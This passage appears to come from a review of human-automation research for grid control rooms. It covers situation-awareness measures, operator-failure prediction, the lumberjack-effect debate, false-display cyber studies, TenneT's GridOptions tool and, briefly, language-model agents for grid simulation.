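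The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) tests knowledge more directly. While the simulation ran, a researcher asked which alarm needed checking first, why it had gone off, and what would change after the participant's action, then scored each answer from 1 to 5. Some participants found the questions intrusive when they were busy. The groups are also hard to compare, because the script had separate questions for people with AI advice about what the suggestion meant, and these people could get their first question in the second minute, while most others got theirs around the sixth.

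Advice may still reduce awareness. Eye tracking showed that people with advice looked mostly at the suggestion box and less at the procedures, so they had fewer chances to work out the cause of the fault themselves, which is the risk Bainbridge described. But this loss does not seem inevitable, because among the people with advice, those who kept closest to the suggested values tended to score higher on SPAM. This correlation may only mean that people who understood the situation were better able to follow the advice.

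### Predicting that an operator will fail

A controller that could detect when an operator was about to fail could offer help in time. It is impractical to have operators wear eye trackers on every shift, so Amazu and colleagues looked for signs in data that control rooms already record: the number of alarms, how many the operator acknowledged, how many screens the operator opened and how long the operator took to act. Their best model, a Bayesian network, classified 89.5 percent of runs correctly. It identified 78 percent of the failures, and 84 percent of its failure predictions were correct.

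These figures are less impressive than they look, because much of the accuracy comes from knowing the scenario. Nearly everyone succeeded in the first scenario and most people failed in the third. By the network's own estimates, a rule that always predicts success in the first two scenarios and failure in the third would be right about 82 percent of the time. The operator's behaviour and the other data add only about seven percentage points. The model also uses totals for the whole run, such as the final number of alarms, which are not known until the run ends.

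How quickly participants first reacted did not help the model predict success. When the researchers added questionnaires to a second model, SART was one of the strongest predictors, and participants with low scores failed more often. But participants filled in SART after the run, when many knew the outcome, and failing may have led them to rate their understanding lower.

Abbas and colleagues came closer to a live warning. They trained a hidden Markov model, which infers an unobserved state from a sequence of observations, on second-by-second logs of the plant, the alarms and the operator's actions. One of its three states appeared only in runs that ended in failure, often well before the end. They report 95.8 percent accuracy for the alarm flood, but do not describe testing the model on people whose data was not used to build it.

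They suggest that the controller could use such a prediction to check the operator's next action and warn of its likely consequences, take over the adjustments if the operator agrees, or alert a supervisor. Alerting a supervisor raises ethical questions because it amounts to reporting on an employee's state of mind. A control room could also use the prediction to hold back minor alarms or call in a colleague. A good predictor would also provide an up-to-date value for $q$, the chance of a missed deadline in the earlier cost example.

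A prediction of failure should still trigger only mild measures at first. About 28 percent of the runs in the experiment ended in failure. If only 2 percent failed in a real control room, and the Bayesian network kept the same error rates, about four in five of its warnings would be false. An unneeded offer of help takes only a few seconds of an operator's time, but a controller that took over in response to these warnings would usually be replacing an operator who was doing fine.

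### A grid recommender and one expert

Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, 2022) tested AI advice on grid problems at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre with a realistic copy of a grid control room. Their Artificial Intelligence-Based Contingency Action Tool (ACAT) recommends remedial actions for the problems that contingency analysis finds. It compares the grid with known stable states, works out the steps that lead to one of them, and uses a neural network to check for new violations. The steps then appear as text on a large monitor.

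ACAT was an early prototype, at level 3 on a nine-level scale of technical readiness. The only participant was a power systems expert who had not worked with this test grid before. After a training session, the expert solved seven scenarios both with and without ACAT, and never saw the same one twice in a day. One console represented the live grid and another allowed trial runs. A paper manual set the limits and deadlines. For example, if a simulated failure would take voltage below 92 percent of its nominal value, the operator had 15 minutes to correct it.

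Operators usually solve such a problem by first checking whether nearby capacitors could raise the voltage. If not, they check whether there is a generator, whether it is running, and, if it is off, whether it can start. They consider disconnecting customers only when these options run out. ACAT's list gives the answer without this reasoning, so an expert who wants to check it has to do much of the reasoning anyway.

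The expert was slower with ACAT in four of the seven scenarios and faster in three, one of which was so familiar by then that the expert solved it from memory. Neither the tool nor the difficulty of the scenario had a statistically significant effect on completion time. The expert also tended to make more or larger changes to the grid when using ACAT. In the end, the expert largely ignored its recommendations and reported trusting it less than the written procedures. One obstacle was that ACAT identified equipment by number, whereas operators use names, so the expert had to translate each recommendation before judging it.

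A chest strap recorded the expert's heartbeat. The intervals between heartbeats usually become more regular under mental load, so lower variability suggests a higher load. Of the six scenarios with enough data, four suggested a higher load with ACAT and one a lower load, while the measures disagreed in the sixth. The students at the formaldehyde plant, in contrast, reported a lower workload. The results may differ because the students received a few steps in place of a long procedure, while the expert received an extra answer to check. A test of a prototype with one participant can't show that AI advice burdens grid operators in general.

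### Trust in words and trust in use

An operator can trust a tool too little or too much. The aim is calibrated trust, where the operator relies on the tool as much as its reliability in the case at hand justifies. Researchers measure trust in several ways, which often give conflicting results.

*Questionnaires* record stated trust. Wenskovitch and colleagues adapted one by Madsen and Gregor that covers whether the system is consistent, whether it is accurate, and whether the user understands it, has faith in it in untested situations, and likes working with it. The expert rated statements from 1 to 5 after each run. A second version asked the same about the written procedures, which gave the researchers a score to compare with the tool's, since the tool's score alone would be hard to interpret.

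*Reliance* is what people do with the advice. Abbas and colleagues counted how often participants clicked to accept a suggestion and measured how far their settings were from the suggested values. Distance is the better measure, because participants often followed the advice and forgot to click, or missed the step. *Eye tracking* shows whether someone looked at the advice, but not whether they believed it. *Heart rate* and *skin conductance* respond to effort and stress, so they are at best indirect evidence of trust.

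How much operators say they trust an AI can differ from how much they use it. One participant in the formaldehyde plant experiment kept to the on-screen procedures, ignored the AI and failed, yet afterwards gave it a higher trust score than a participant who had relied on it did. Abbas and colleagues think the participant believed, in hindsight, that the AI would have led to a better result. Conversely, those who turned to the AI only when time ran out did so because they had no better option, whatever they thought of it. A grid company that surveys its operators about a new tool should therefore also check the logs to see when they follow its advice.

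Neither measure shows whether trust is well calibrated unless the tool is sometimes wrong. The researchers treated the advice at the formaldehyde plant as close to ideal. Following it was therefore nearly always right, so the experiment could not show whether participants would have noticed a bad suggestion. Experiments in which the automation fails address that question.

### What changes with practice

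All these results come from people who were new to the tools. The students spent about an hour on the three scenarios, always in the same order, so they were more practised and more tired by the time they reached the alarm flood. Amazu and colleagues note that they measured only immediate effects.

In the ACAT test, the expert repeated three scenarios without the tool, and the times fell from 591 to 194 seconds, from 468 to 150 and from 462 to 190. Repeating a scenario saved about two thirds of the time, far more than any average difference between working with and without ACAT. A company that tests a recommender for only a day could easily mistake this learning for a benefit of the tool, or reject a good tool because its operators had not yet learned to use it.

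Operators who accept good advice for months may also lose skill in the way Bainbridge predicted. A one-hour experiment cannot detect this loss because it is too short for skills to fade. A company could check for it by testing its operators without the tool, both before introducing it and after six months or a year of use, with unfamiliar scenarios that nobody can solve from memory.

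## Simulator experiments: taking over when automation or displays fail

The students at the formaldehyde plant faced no bad advice or false readings. In other experiments, researchers stop the automation, break the equipment it controls or put false readings on the screens, and then measure how well people cope.

### More automation, harder falls

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the idea that a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves results while the automation works and worsens them when it fails. This is called the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder. The main evidence is their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation.

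Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers worked with rank orders. They ranked the versions in each experiment from least to most automated, ranked the results as well, and counted differences that were not statistically significant as ties. Kendall's tau measures how well the two rankings agree. It is +1 if the score rises with every step up in automation, −1 if it falls with every step, and 0 if there is no consistent relation.

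| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The first two rows show the trade-off. The evidence for the last two is weaker, because both results are close to the usual threshold for statistical significance and two of the eleven experiments on awareness found that awareness rose with automation.

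Tau also measures consistency and ignores size. An experiment with two versions scores +1 whether automation saves a second or ten minutes, as long as the difference is significant. A grid company therefore can't use these averages to work out how many more overloads its operators would mishandle, and it needs figures of its own. Suppose that more automation gains $G$ in each event it handles properly and costs an extra $L$ when it fails, and that it fails in a share $f$ of events. It is worth having if

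$$(1-f)\,G > f\,L \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad f < \frac{G}{G+L}$$

If a failure does 50 times as much harm as a routine success does good, the automation has to work in more than 98 percent of events to be a net benefit.

The trade-off looked sharpest in six experiments where automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. The average was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. Judging by the results for individual experiments, though, only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is much less reliable than it looks. The researchers concluded that people should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions wherever takeovers are a serious concern. Grid control rooms already divide the work in roughly this way.

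### Licensed crews and a stuck valve

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the same prediction on licensed nuclear crews rather than students. Eight crews worked at Halden, a Norwegian laboratory, in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole plant and its control room. Each crew used computerised procedures at four degrees of automation, starting from manual.

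The crews spent about half an hour testing the valves that relieve excess pressure, which meant opening and closing 16 pilot valves. One pilot valve failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The software could not continue because its next step required that valve to be closed. The best response was to close a separate block valve. The simulator then added a new disturbance and later an automatic reactor shutdown, and each made the stuck valve matter again.

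The degree of automation had no significant effect on response time, task performance or workload. Situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of the prediction. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a set of slides by Jamieson and Skraaning on this and three other simulator studies, gives a borderline p-value of 0.05 for the awareness result. But with more automation, the operators rated their cooperation with the software lower and reported more difficulty with the procedures. Both of these differences were statistically clearer (p = 0.01 or less).

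The other studies in the slides do not support the prediction, but none is strong evidence against it. In a 2002 French simulator study, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no effect on how people handled failures. Judging by the statistics, only six people took part. Most were engineers, and they worked alone. In a 2009 study at Halden, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while crews helped whenever something failed. The researchers searched 144 cases for signs that operators had lost track of the plant and found 17 probable ones. After experts reviewed these, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance was absent.

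The oldest study, from 1998, points to a more basic problem, the difficulty of measuring how automated a scenario is. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to calculate this for six scenarios from the simulator's logs, using the number of automatic actions, their duration and various combinations. Different formulas could produce almost any ranking of the scenarios. In a grid control room, too, nobody could say for certain whether a busy evening was "more automated" than a quiet one.

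### Was it a proper test?

Wickens and colleagues made five objections to the stuck-valve experiment. The first is that it tested the wrong kind of failure, because a valve broke while the procedure software worked as intended. The lumberjack effect concerns failures of the aid itself, such as a wrong recommendation or a sudden shutdown. An aid that helps crews manage faults could easily improve their response to a broken valve.

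This objection is valid, but it applies less broadly than it seems to. The stuck valve stopped the software, and the crew had to work out what to do without it. A breaker that fails to open would halt an automatic switching sequence on a grid in the same way. The experiment is therefore useful evidence about broken equipment, but poor evidence about a controller that recommends the wrong breaker without indicating any uncertainty.

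Their objection to the awareness score is also convincing. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various process measurements had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' ratings. But an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open, or that the flow on the overloaded line matters without knowing that it has reached 1,200 megawatts. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that the fault ran through the whole scenario, so the ratings drew on knowledge that the operators had kept updating. They add that no measure of awareness is well validated for process control. That may be so, but a rating given at the end can include things that the crew worked out too late to use.

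A sample as small as eight crews can miss a real effect. In their reply, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning added data from two more scenarios and again found no effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They estimated that this analysis had a 94 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed (its statistical power). This answers most of the objection, although they could have missed a smaller effect.

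Every crew met a stuck valve in all four conditions, so only the first can have been a real surprise. People often miss the first failure of a reliable aid but catch later ones, and collecting more data of the same kind would not remove this effect of expectation. Still, some crews never found the block valve and others found it late, so the crews were not simply repeating a known solution.

Wickens and colleagues also point out, and Jamieson and Skraaning concede, that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so nobody can compare the two sides of the trade-off. Finally, they argue that the operators' complaints deserved more weight. Experienced operators often sense that a way of working leaves them little spare capacity before their response times show it. Complaints may reflect only a dislike of unfamiliar software, but a grid company that hears them during a trial should find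 out the cause.

The meta-analysis shows a real pattern in laboratory tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning are right that nobody has shown it to hold reliably for expert crews in realistic simulators, but their own experiment does not show that it disappears there. A company that wants to know how its operators would cope without a controller has to remove the controller without notice in a simulator and observe how they respond.

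### What counts as a failure of automation

The dispute over the valve turned into a wider one about definitions. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that definitions of automation failure have been either too narrow or too broad to test predictions properly. They propose three categories, which apply easily to software that relieves overloads:

- *Elementary failures*: the software crashes, or a programming error makes it stop.
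- *Systemic failures*: the software runs as its designers intended, but a faulty sensor tells it that a healthy line is overloaded.
- *Breakdowns in interaction*: the software switches to another mode, and nothing on the screen tells the operator.

Experiments have mostly used sudden, unexplained failures because these are easy to stage. Operators know when their software has crashed, but software that acts on a false reading appears to be working normally and may keep undoing their corrections.

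Some researchers would divide the field differently. In *Framing Automation and Human Error*, van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) propose four classes based on how people and automation interact, to complement a scheme based on visible symptoms. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that human factors specialists should concentrate on what the interface conveys, since accidents also happen when automation works exactly as designed. Skraaning and Jamieson acknowledge that there is no evidence yet that people respond differently to each of their categories. Drill planners can still use the list as a reminder to include failures other than a crash.

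### Adjustable automation and vetoes

If full automation leaves people badly placed to take over, a natural remedy is to let them decide how much to automate at any moment. *Preliminary Framework for Human-Automation Collaboration* (Oxstrand, Le Blanc and Spielman, 2015) describes two experiments on this at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre. The participants had no experience of nuclear operations and ran a simplified process with two product streams. Some worked manually, some supervised full automation, and some chose from actions the software proposed. Others had adjustable automation, which let them delegate any of four tasks and take them back.

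In the first experiment, results differed little between adjustable automation and choosing from proposals. The second experiment showed the trade-off that Wickens and colleagues describe, in which more automation gave better results in normal operation but worse awareness and worse results after a fault. Manual control was less efficient but steadier. People who chose from proposals handled faults about as well as those in manual control, though they gained less in normal operation. Adjustable automation performed nearly as well as full automation in normal operation, but it did not improve awareness or fault handling compared with choosing from proposals.

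This is disappointing for adjustable automation and mildly encouraging for how most grid operators would use a recommender. Oxstrand and colleagues warn that the simple process and the inexperienced participants may explain why their results differ from earlier, more favourable ones.

*Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* (Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, 2022), a study for the US nuclear regulator, used simulated emergency procedures to compare automation that waits for an operator's approval with automation that acts unless the operator vetoes it in time. The veto made some responses faster but did not reliably reduce workload. In some scenarios, operators felt more pressed for time with it, particularly on the simpler tasks. A likely reason is that they had to keep up with the machine instead of setting the pace themselves. Control rooms considering a veto window to relieve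 operators should first check that the countdown does not add to the strain.

Overall trust did not differ between the two arrangements, but people's prior beliefs did make a difference. Watkins and colleagues suggest that people who expect automation to be perfect may need separate training.

### Does it help to show what the automation is doing?

A screen that explains the automation might let operators keep up with it. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) point out in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* that engineers use "transparency" in two opposite senses. It can mean that operators *see into* the automation, because the screen shows its goals and workings, or that they *see through* it, because it works so smoothly in the background that they never notice it.

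The best-known model of the first kind comes from US military research and has three levels. The first level would show the controller's aim and planned action, such as bringing the overloaded line below 1,000 megawatts by opening a breaker. The second would add the reason, such as that this breaker diverts the most power without overloading another line. The third would add the expected result and its uncertainty, perhaps 940 megawatts, but less certain because one substation has stopped reporting.

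Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the experiments on this model, all of which used military tasks, and were not convinced. Performance and trust improved in some experiments, but effects on workload were mostly weak or limited to certain questions, and effects on situation awareness were small or absent. The results are hard to combine because designers put different information at the same level in different experiments.

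Detailed information about the automation can also overload operators and distract them from their main tasks, as Skraaning and colleagues say happened in the 2009 Halden experiment. But that experiment also varied staffing, overview displays and scenario difficulty, so it is hard to say how much information is too much.

Hiding the automation can be far worse. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a program called MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep a climb. Its designers expected it to run unnoticed, and the flight manual did not mention it. In two fatal accidents the sensor was wrong, and the pilots fought a system they did not know how to identify or stop. But silent automation also saves many lives by correcting skids in cars. Skraaning and colleagues want designers to decide deliberately whether automation should explain its actions, and to test that decision in realistic situations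 with people in the loop.

A middle course seems best for grids and buildings. The controller can work quietly while its inputs agree and its actions have the expected effect. When either condition fails, the screen should show what the controller is doing, which reading it relies on and how to stop it. If a building controller has closed a chiller valve because of one temperature sensor, the facilities manager needs the sensor's name more than a full account of the optimising program.

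### Lost awareness and lost skill

People may cope badly after a breakdown because they have lost track of the process or because they have lost the skill to run it. Laboratory experiments mostly measure the first problem. Like the one at the formaldehyde plant, they are too short to show skill loss, and many participants never had the skill.

The Halden results fit this distinction. The operators in the 2009 experiment were unfamiliar with automation that took active control of the whole plant, so they had presumably kept the skills that such automation might erode. Their good performance is consistent with Bainbridge's suspicion about former manual operators, but it gives a grid company little evidence about how operators will perform if they have used a recommender since the start of their careers.

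Lost awareness and lost skill also need different remedies. A clear display or a few minutes of warning can restore awareness but not skill. A company can tell the two problems apart in a simulator by fully briefing operators before the takeover. Those who still struggle after the briefing need practice.

### False displays in a reactor control room

An operator who takes over may also have been deceived about the state of the plant. *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant* (Adams, 2019) reports a pilot study by Sandia and Idaho national laboratories in the United States. Two licensed reactor operators, with 60 years of experience between them, worked through ten abnormal scenarios in three days. In some of these, the researchers had changed the displays to show false information. Cameras, eye trackers and simulator logs recorded what the operators did, and the operators explained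 their decisions afterwards.

The operators kept the simulated plant safe, but in some cases its automatic systems acted first, so the safe outcome was partly due to automation. Those systems apparently still received accurate measurements, while the operators' screens did not. An intruder who falsified both sets of measurements would have removed much of the protection.

The eye trackers showed that the operators looked near the false displays, but not whether they believed them. Adams concluded from the interviews that an operator's job is to keep the plant safe by following procedures, not to diagnose the problem. This is sensible where the procedures lead to a safe state whatever the cause, but it fails if a false reading leads the crew to the wrong procedure. Adams planned to test that case next.

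Two people are too few to measure how often such a crew would fail. Ten successes would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26 percent, even if all ten scenarios had contained false readings and each counted as an independent test.

Interviews from Halden support the finding about procedures. *The operator's role in cybersecurity* (Nystad, 2023) summarises interviews with 20 operators and managers from four nuclear crews in the United States and Sweden. All the crews said they would report a suspected attack, follow their existing operating procedures and bring the plant to a safe condition. They would diagnose the problem later, because an attack is hard to tell from a technical fault. Three of the four crews said they would first assume a technical fault. Some mentioned simultaneous failures in unrelated systems, or a mouse pointer that moved by itself, as signs of something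 other than a technical fault.

Nystad also describes a simulator study in which eight nuclear operators, each working alone, faced four ambiguous problems. Before the last two, the researchers warned them of a possible cyber incident. Three operators then raised the possibility of an attack, four times in all, but the warning made no significant difference to their workload, confidence or understanding of the situation. A study this small could miss a moderate effect.

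Grid operators can copy only part of the nuclear approach, since they cannot shut the grid down while others investigate. Their nearest equivalent to a safe condition is probably to stop planned switching, bring reserve plants into service, and telephone the substation before disconnecting any customers. These cautious steps make sense whether or not the reading is correct.

### Air traffic controllers and false aircraft

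Air traffic controllers, like grid operators, manage distant objects they know mainly through a screen. Nystad reports an online exercise with five licensed Norwegian controllers. It began with normal traffic, followed by a faulty radar elsewhere and one aircraft with inaccurate data. Then three aircraft showed plainly wrong altitudes. In the final scenario, aircraft jumped back to earlier positions, a duplicate aircraft appeared, and intruders put a message on the screen.

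The controllers did not suspect an attack until that last scenario, because they had never experienced one and each earlier oddity had an ordinary explanation. As the exercise went on, their workload rose, and their overview of the situation and trust in their systems declined. Once they suspected an attack, they changed their approach and tried to put the aircraft in a position to land without help from the ground. This change is a reason to pass intrusion warnings to operators even where procedures come first.

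Hagl, Boonsong and colleagues (2026), in *Fake Aircraft, Real Threats*, tested whether training helps. Eight experienced Swedish controllers did three 25-minute simulator runs, the first only for practice. They had to report six kinds of attack, including cloned aircraft, false altitudes and aircraft that ignored instructions. A correct report earned between 50 and 100 points, depending on how quickly it was made. A wrong report, or no report within eight minutes, lost 100 points. The researchers then weighted the points by how often participants detected each kind of attack.

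The average score was −391 after a short briefing and −199 after a training video, and seven of the eight controllers improved. The minus signs mean less than they seem to. If the group detects a share $d$ of one kind of attack and earns $R$ points on average for each detection, the weighting gives an average score, before any extra wrong reports, of

$$d(1-d)R - (1-d)\,d \times 100 = d(1-d)(R-100)$$

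Since $R$ cannot exceed 100, this can never be positive, however skilled the group. The size of the scores is more worrying. The researchers divided each total by the number of attacks, and a missed attack costs at most 100 points, so an average of −391 implies several wrong reports for every real attack, unless the published account of the scoring is incomplete. Controllers who had been told to expect attacks may have begun to see attacks where there were none, which on a grid would mean distrusting good readings during an ordinary fault.

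Hagl and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement may have come from the video, from practice or from both, because everyone did the runs in the same order and nobody repeated a run without the video. The attacks also came at random, so no two runs were alike. The controllers rated their own situation awareness at just over 4 out of 6 both when their detection was poor and when it was better. Asking operators whether they understand the situation therefore seems a weak check on whether their screens have misled them.

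Larger trials are possible. For *Safety vs. Security* (2019), researchers put 30 airline pilots in a flight simulator and interfered with their landing guidance, collision avoidance and ground-proximity warnings.

The finding that people explain the first false readings as faults, and need practice to do otherwise, should carry over to grids. The detection scores carry over less well. One Swedish controller said the simulator lacked the equipment used at work to tell a pilot's error from an attack. Grid operators can have similar aids in the physical checks described earlier. However, a controller can get an answer from a pilot by radio at once, while a grid operator may have to send someone to an unstaffed substation.

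None of these experiments included grid operators, so the evidence on how they would handle takeovers and false displays is indirect. A direct test would put whole crews at their own screens and have the controller fail without warning. It would include at least one scenario in which false readings point to the wrong remedy, and another in which an ordinary fault looks like an attack.

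## Grid control rooms: tools in service and what operators say of them

Some grid operators already work with software that proposes remedial actions. The best-documented example is GridOptions at TenneT, the Dutch transmission company. *Power Grid Topology Control*, a survey published in June 2026, calls it the first tool used in real control rooms to help operators decide how to reroute power. Operators use it to plan the next day, and they make every decision themselves. More ambitious systems, including language models that run grid simulations, are still designs or prototypes.

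### How GridOptions builds a plan

*GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool's first version, which TenneT developed with Artelys, the winner of the 2023 L2RPN contest. It covers part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid, where cheap land has attracted many solar parks and the lines have little spare capacity. Each evening, operators check whether the next day's forecast flows would overload anything.

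The tool's only remedy is to rearrange nine substations. The lines at a substation connect to busbars, which are thick conductors, and a switch called a coupler joins one busbar to another. Opening the coupler splits the substation in two, so power takes different routes through the grid. This is much cheaper than paying a power plant to change its output, but there are too many combinations for a person to search by hand.

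The full method has five steps:

1. Estimate the flows for every permitted arrangement at each time of the next day, both with the grid intact and after the loss of any one element. No more than three couplers may be open at once. A simplified calculation makes this fast enough.
2. Discard arrangements that would break a limit, and favour those that stay safe for many hours.
3. Join arrangements into plans for the whole day.
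4. Group the plans by the substations they use and keep a few from each group, usually 20 to 30 in total.
5. Recalculate these plans in the more exact simulator that TenneT's operators already use.

In the third step, the software gives each plan a cost

$$C = \sum_i w_i c_i$$

where the $c_i$ measure line loading (with the grid intact and after one loss), the number of times operators must switch, the number of open couplers, and the amount of switching at each change. The weights $w_i$ express how much each of these matters. Suppose plan A needs no switching but loads a line to 98 percent, while plan B changes two substations in the morning and keeps the line at 85 percent. Score the loadings as 0.98 and 0.85, and the switching as 0 and 0.2. With weights of 0.8 for loading and 0.2 for switching, A costs 0.78 and B costs 0.72, so B is better. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, A costs 0.29 and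 B costs 0.40, so A is better. The software draws many sets of weights at random, which puts both kinds of plan on the list and leaves the operator to decide which matters more.

Random draws can miss good plans. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (2026) develops an exact method for a similar problem, using objectives taken from GridOptions, but does not compare the method numerically with GridOptions. It is therefore still unknown how far the tool's plans fall short of the best possible ones.

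### What the operator sees and does

The operator opens a dashboard with a table of plans. For each time of day, it shows the highest line loading with the grid intact and after a single failure, the number of substations to change, and the number of open couplers. Yellow and red mark values above warning thresholds. The default plan keeps all couplers closed, which operators prefer if it is safe. In the published example, a single failure would overload the grid at many hours of the day under the default plan, but at only one time under an alternative.

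The operator can then look up the results for a particular hour and see the new switch positions, drawn in the same style as in the energy management system. The operator's choice among the options may depend on information the software lacks, such as a late change in maintenance. The operator then arranges the switching. This is roughly level 3 on the ten-level scale described earlier, where the software narrows the options and the operator decides and acts.

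Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, argue that showing operators the strengths and weaknesses of several options makes better use of their expertise than giving them a single recommendation to accept or reject. They expect this approach to reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance on the tool. Their argument is plausible, especially since the expert who tested the ACAT recommender largely ignored its ready-made answers, but they report no experiment comparing the two approaches.

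The first version in service was simpler than the five-step process. Calculating new plans every day took too long, and operators would have had to understand unfamiliar plans each evening. TenneT therefore gave them a fixed shortlist. Each day the software recalculates only how those plans would perform under the new forecast. The developers update the list less often, for example once a month, after evaluating new plans with the operators. This gives operators time to learn each plan before they need it, but the list may contain nothing suitable for an unusual day.

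Viebahn and colleagues report that simple plans can often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 percent, enough to bring a line at 110 percent of its limit back within it. They also found the proposed plans significantly better than the plans operators often consider. The paper compares plans but does not report how often operators followed one or whether overloads became rarer, and it leaves a detailed analysis over many days to a later article. Most of what is known about the tool comes from people who built it or worked with its developers.

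### An overload that the forecast missed

For the master's thesis *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, Koster (2025) observed eight operators in a TenneT control room during two half-shifts and spoke with four of them. Each operator had six screens, and all of them shared a large display wall. They moved between separate programs for live measurements, forecasts, electricity prices, weather, maintenance and messages to power producers. GridOptions was one more source to compare with their own judgement, and Koster describes it as in an early stage of development.

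During one shift, an operator saw a line's loading reach 110 percent, though the forecast showed no congestion there, and began to prepare a backup plan. At 120 percent the alarms went off. The operator used the control system's simulator to test two ways to reroute the power, but neither was good enough. Redispatch, which means paying producers to change their output, would have taken too long, so the operator isolated a section of the grid. This relieved the line but left that area unable to withstand another failure.

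With this temporary fix in place, the operator asked two producers to cut their output by a combined 50 megawatts. The operator looked for the cause only afterwards, and found that a plant that had declared zero output was producing 70 megawatts.

GridOptions played no part in this sequence because it works from forecasts, and this forecast was wrong. Koster notes that new forecasts arrived only every one to three hours. Under pressure, operators sometimes watched little more than a bar chart of line loadings, and extra information about longer-term issues only got in the way. The tool therefore helps with emergencies mainly by preventing some of them the evening before.

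Faster tools might help closer to real time. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) reports that a manual search for switching options during planning takes about 45 minutes in Germany, while operators in Belgium aim for less than 30. Both figures exceed the 20 minutes available for the overloaded line in the earlier examples. Operators would still have to check the results of an automatic search. The paper's optimiser tests whether the grid would stay within its limits after a failure, but operators must do any further studies, such as those of short circuits and stability.

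### Three ways to share control

Leyli-abadi and colleagues, including researchers at TenneT and RTE, describe three modes of interaction between people and AI. The last column applies them to the overloaded line.

| Mode | Who decides and acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted full human control | AI gathers and analyses information and may suggest decisions; the operator carries out every action | Software proposes three remedies, and the operator chooses one and opens the breaker |
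| Joint human-AI decision-making | Either can observe, decide and act, and each keeps the other informed | Software manages voltages while the operator relieves the line |
| Full AI-based control | AI performs whole tasks that the operator selects and combines | The operator orders the software to keep the line below 1,000 megawatts |

The researchers place GridOptions in the first mode. Before TenneT introduced it, operators thought of the remedies and carried them out themselves. The researchers want to change this gradually, so that operators can learn how the tool behaves and build justified trust in it. They would explore the other modes only after the tool has proved reliable, robust and easy to understand. It currently does not estimate the uncertainty of its results, and operators cannot enter their own plans to compare with the tool's.

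The third mode raises Bainbridge's problem of lost practice, because the operator must be able to return to detailed manual control if the software develops a fault. The framework also does not specify how reliable a tool must be before a company gives it more authority. To decide this, a company would need its own error rates and costs, as in the earlier comparison of a person's decisions with a controller's.

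### From one-way advice to two-way cooperation

RTE's 2020 design for an assistant already went beyond one-way advice. Marot and colleagues define an assistant as software that makes operators more efficient at some tasks while still developing their skills. They would replace the separate screens with a single interface organised around tasks, an idea they call hypervision. For example, an operator would see that a line needs attention by 18:00, along with the relevant measurements and possible remedies, instead of finding each in a different program. The assistant could also help divide the work among the operators on duty.

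The design draws on a psychological distinction between fast intuition and slow reasoning. Machine learning would strengthen intuition by quickly suggesting actions that worked in similar situations, while the operator would do the reasoning and stay responsible for the decision. Marot and colleagues, like Bainbridge, want operators to keep solving some problems by hand. They also warn that an assistant could wrongly infer what an operator wants and get in the way.

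*Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support* (Viebahn, Niforatos and Koster) classifies today's tools, including GridOptions, as one-way assistance. With two-way cooperation, the operator could set a goal or limit, and the software would revise its plan and show the effect of the change. For the overloaded line, the operator might rule out any switching at substation B because a maintenance crew is working there. The software might then find a plan that brings the line to 970 megawatts instead of 940 and needs one more switching action. The operator could accept this plan or change the limit again.

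Koster's thesis works out how such cooperation would differ with the time available:

- *The day before*, forecasts may disagree about where congestion will occur. The operator asks for plans for two different forecasts, then has the software check whether one plan would work for both.
- *Later the same day*, the operator notices that most good plans change the same substation. The operator fixes that change and asks the software to improve the rest. Once the operator adopts a plan, the software retests it against each new forecast and sends a warning when the plan is no longer enough.
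- *In real time*, the operator limits the search to one region and five minutes, then chooses from the results.

The retesting could be especially useful, because an operator who approved a plan at noon may not notice that a new forecast has made it inadequate. Koster's mock-up of the interface has a timeline that shows operators how the forecast has changed and how well each plan has held up.

A TenneT researcher and the lead engineer of the optimisation tool reviewed the mock-up and considered it feasible. The engineer questioned how much the operator should steer, and thought an optimiser should ideally do the job alone once it has the right limits. That would save time, but it assumes the operator can state every relevant limit in advance. People often recognise a missing limit only when they see a plan that violates it. No operators took part in the review, partly because of staff shortages,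 so it is not yet known whether they would find repeated revision useful or tiresome.

### Language models that run grid studies

Language models offer another form of two-way interaction, since an operator can ask for a study in ordinary words. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes RTE's first step toward this. Picault and Goubet connected language-model agents to pypowsybl, a grid simulator that RTE uses, through a standard interface for AI tools. The agents can load a grid, change it, simulate failures and retrieve the results.

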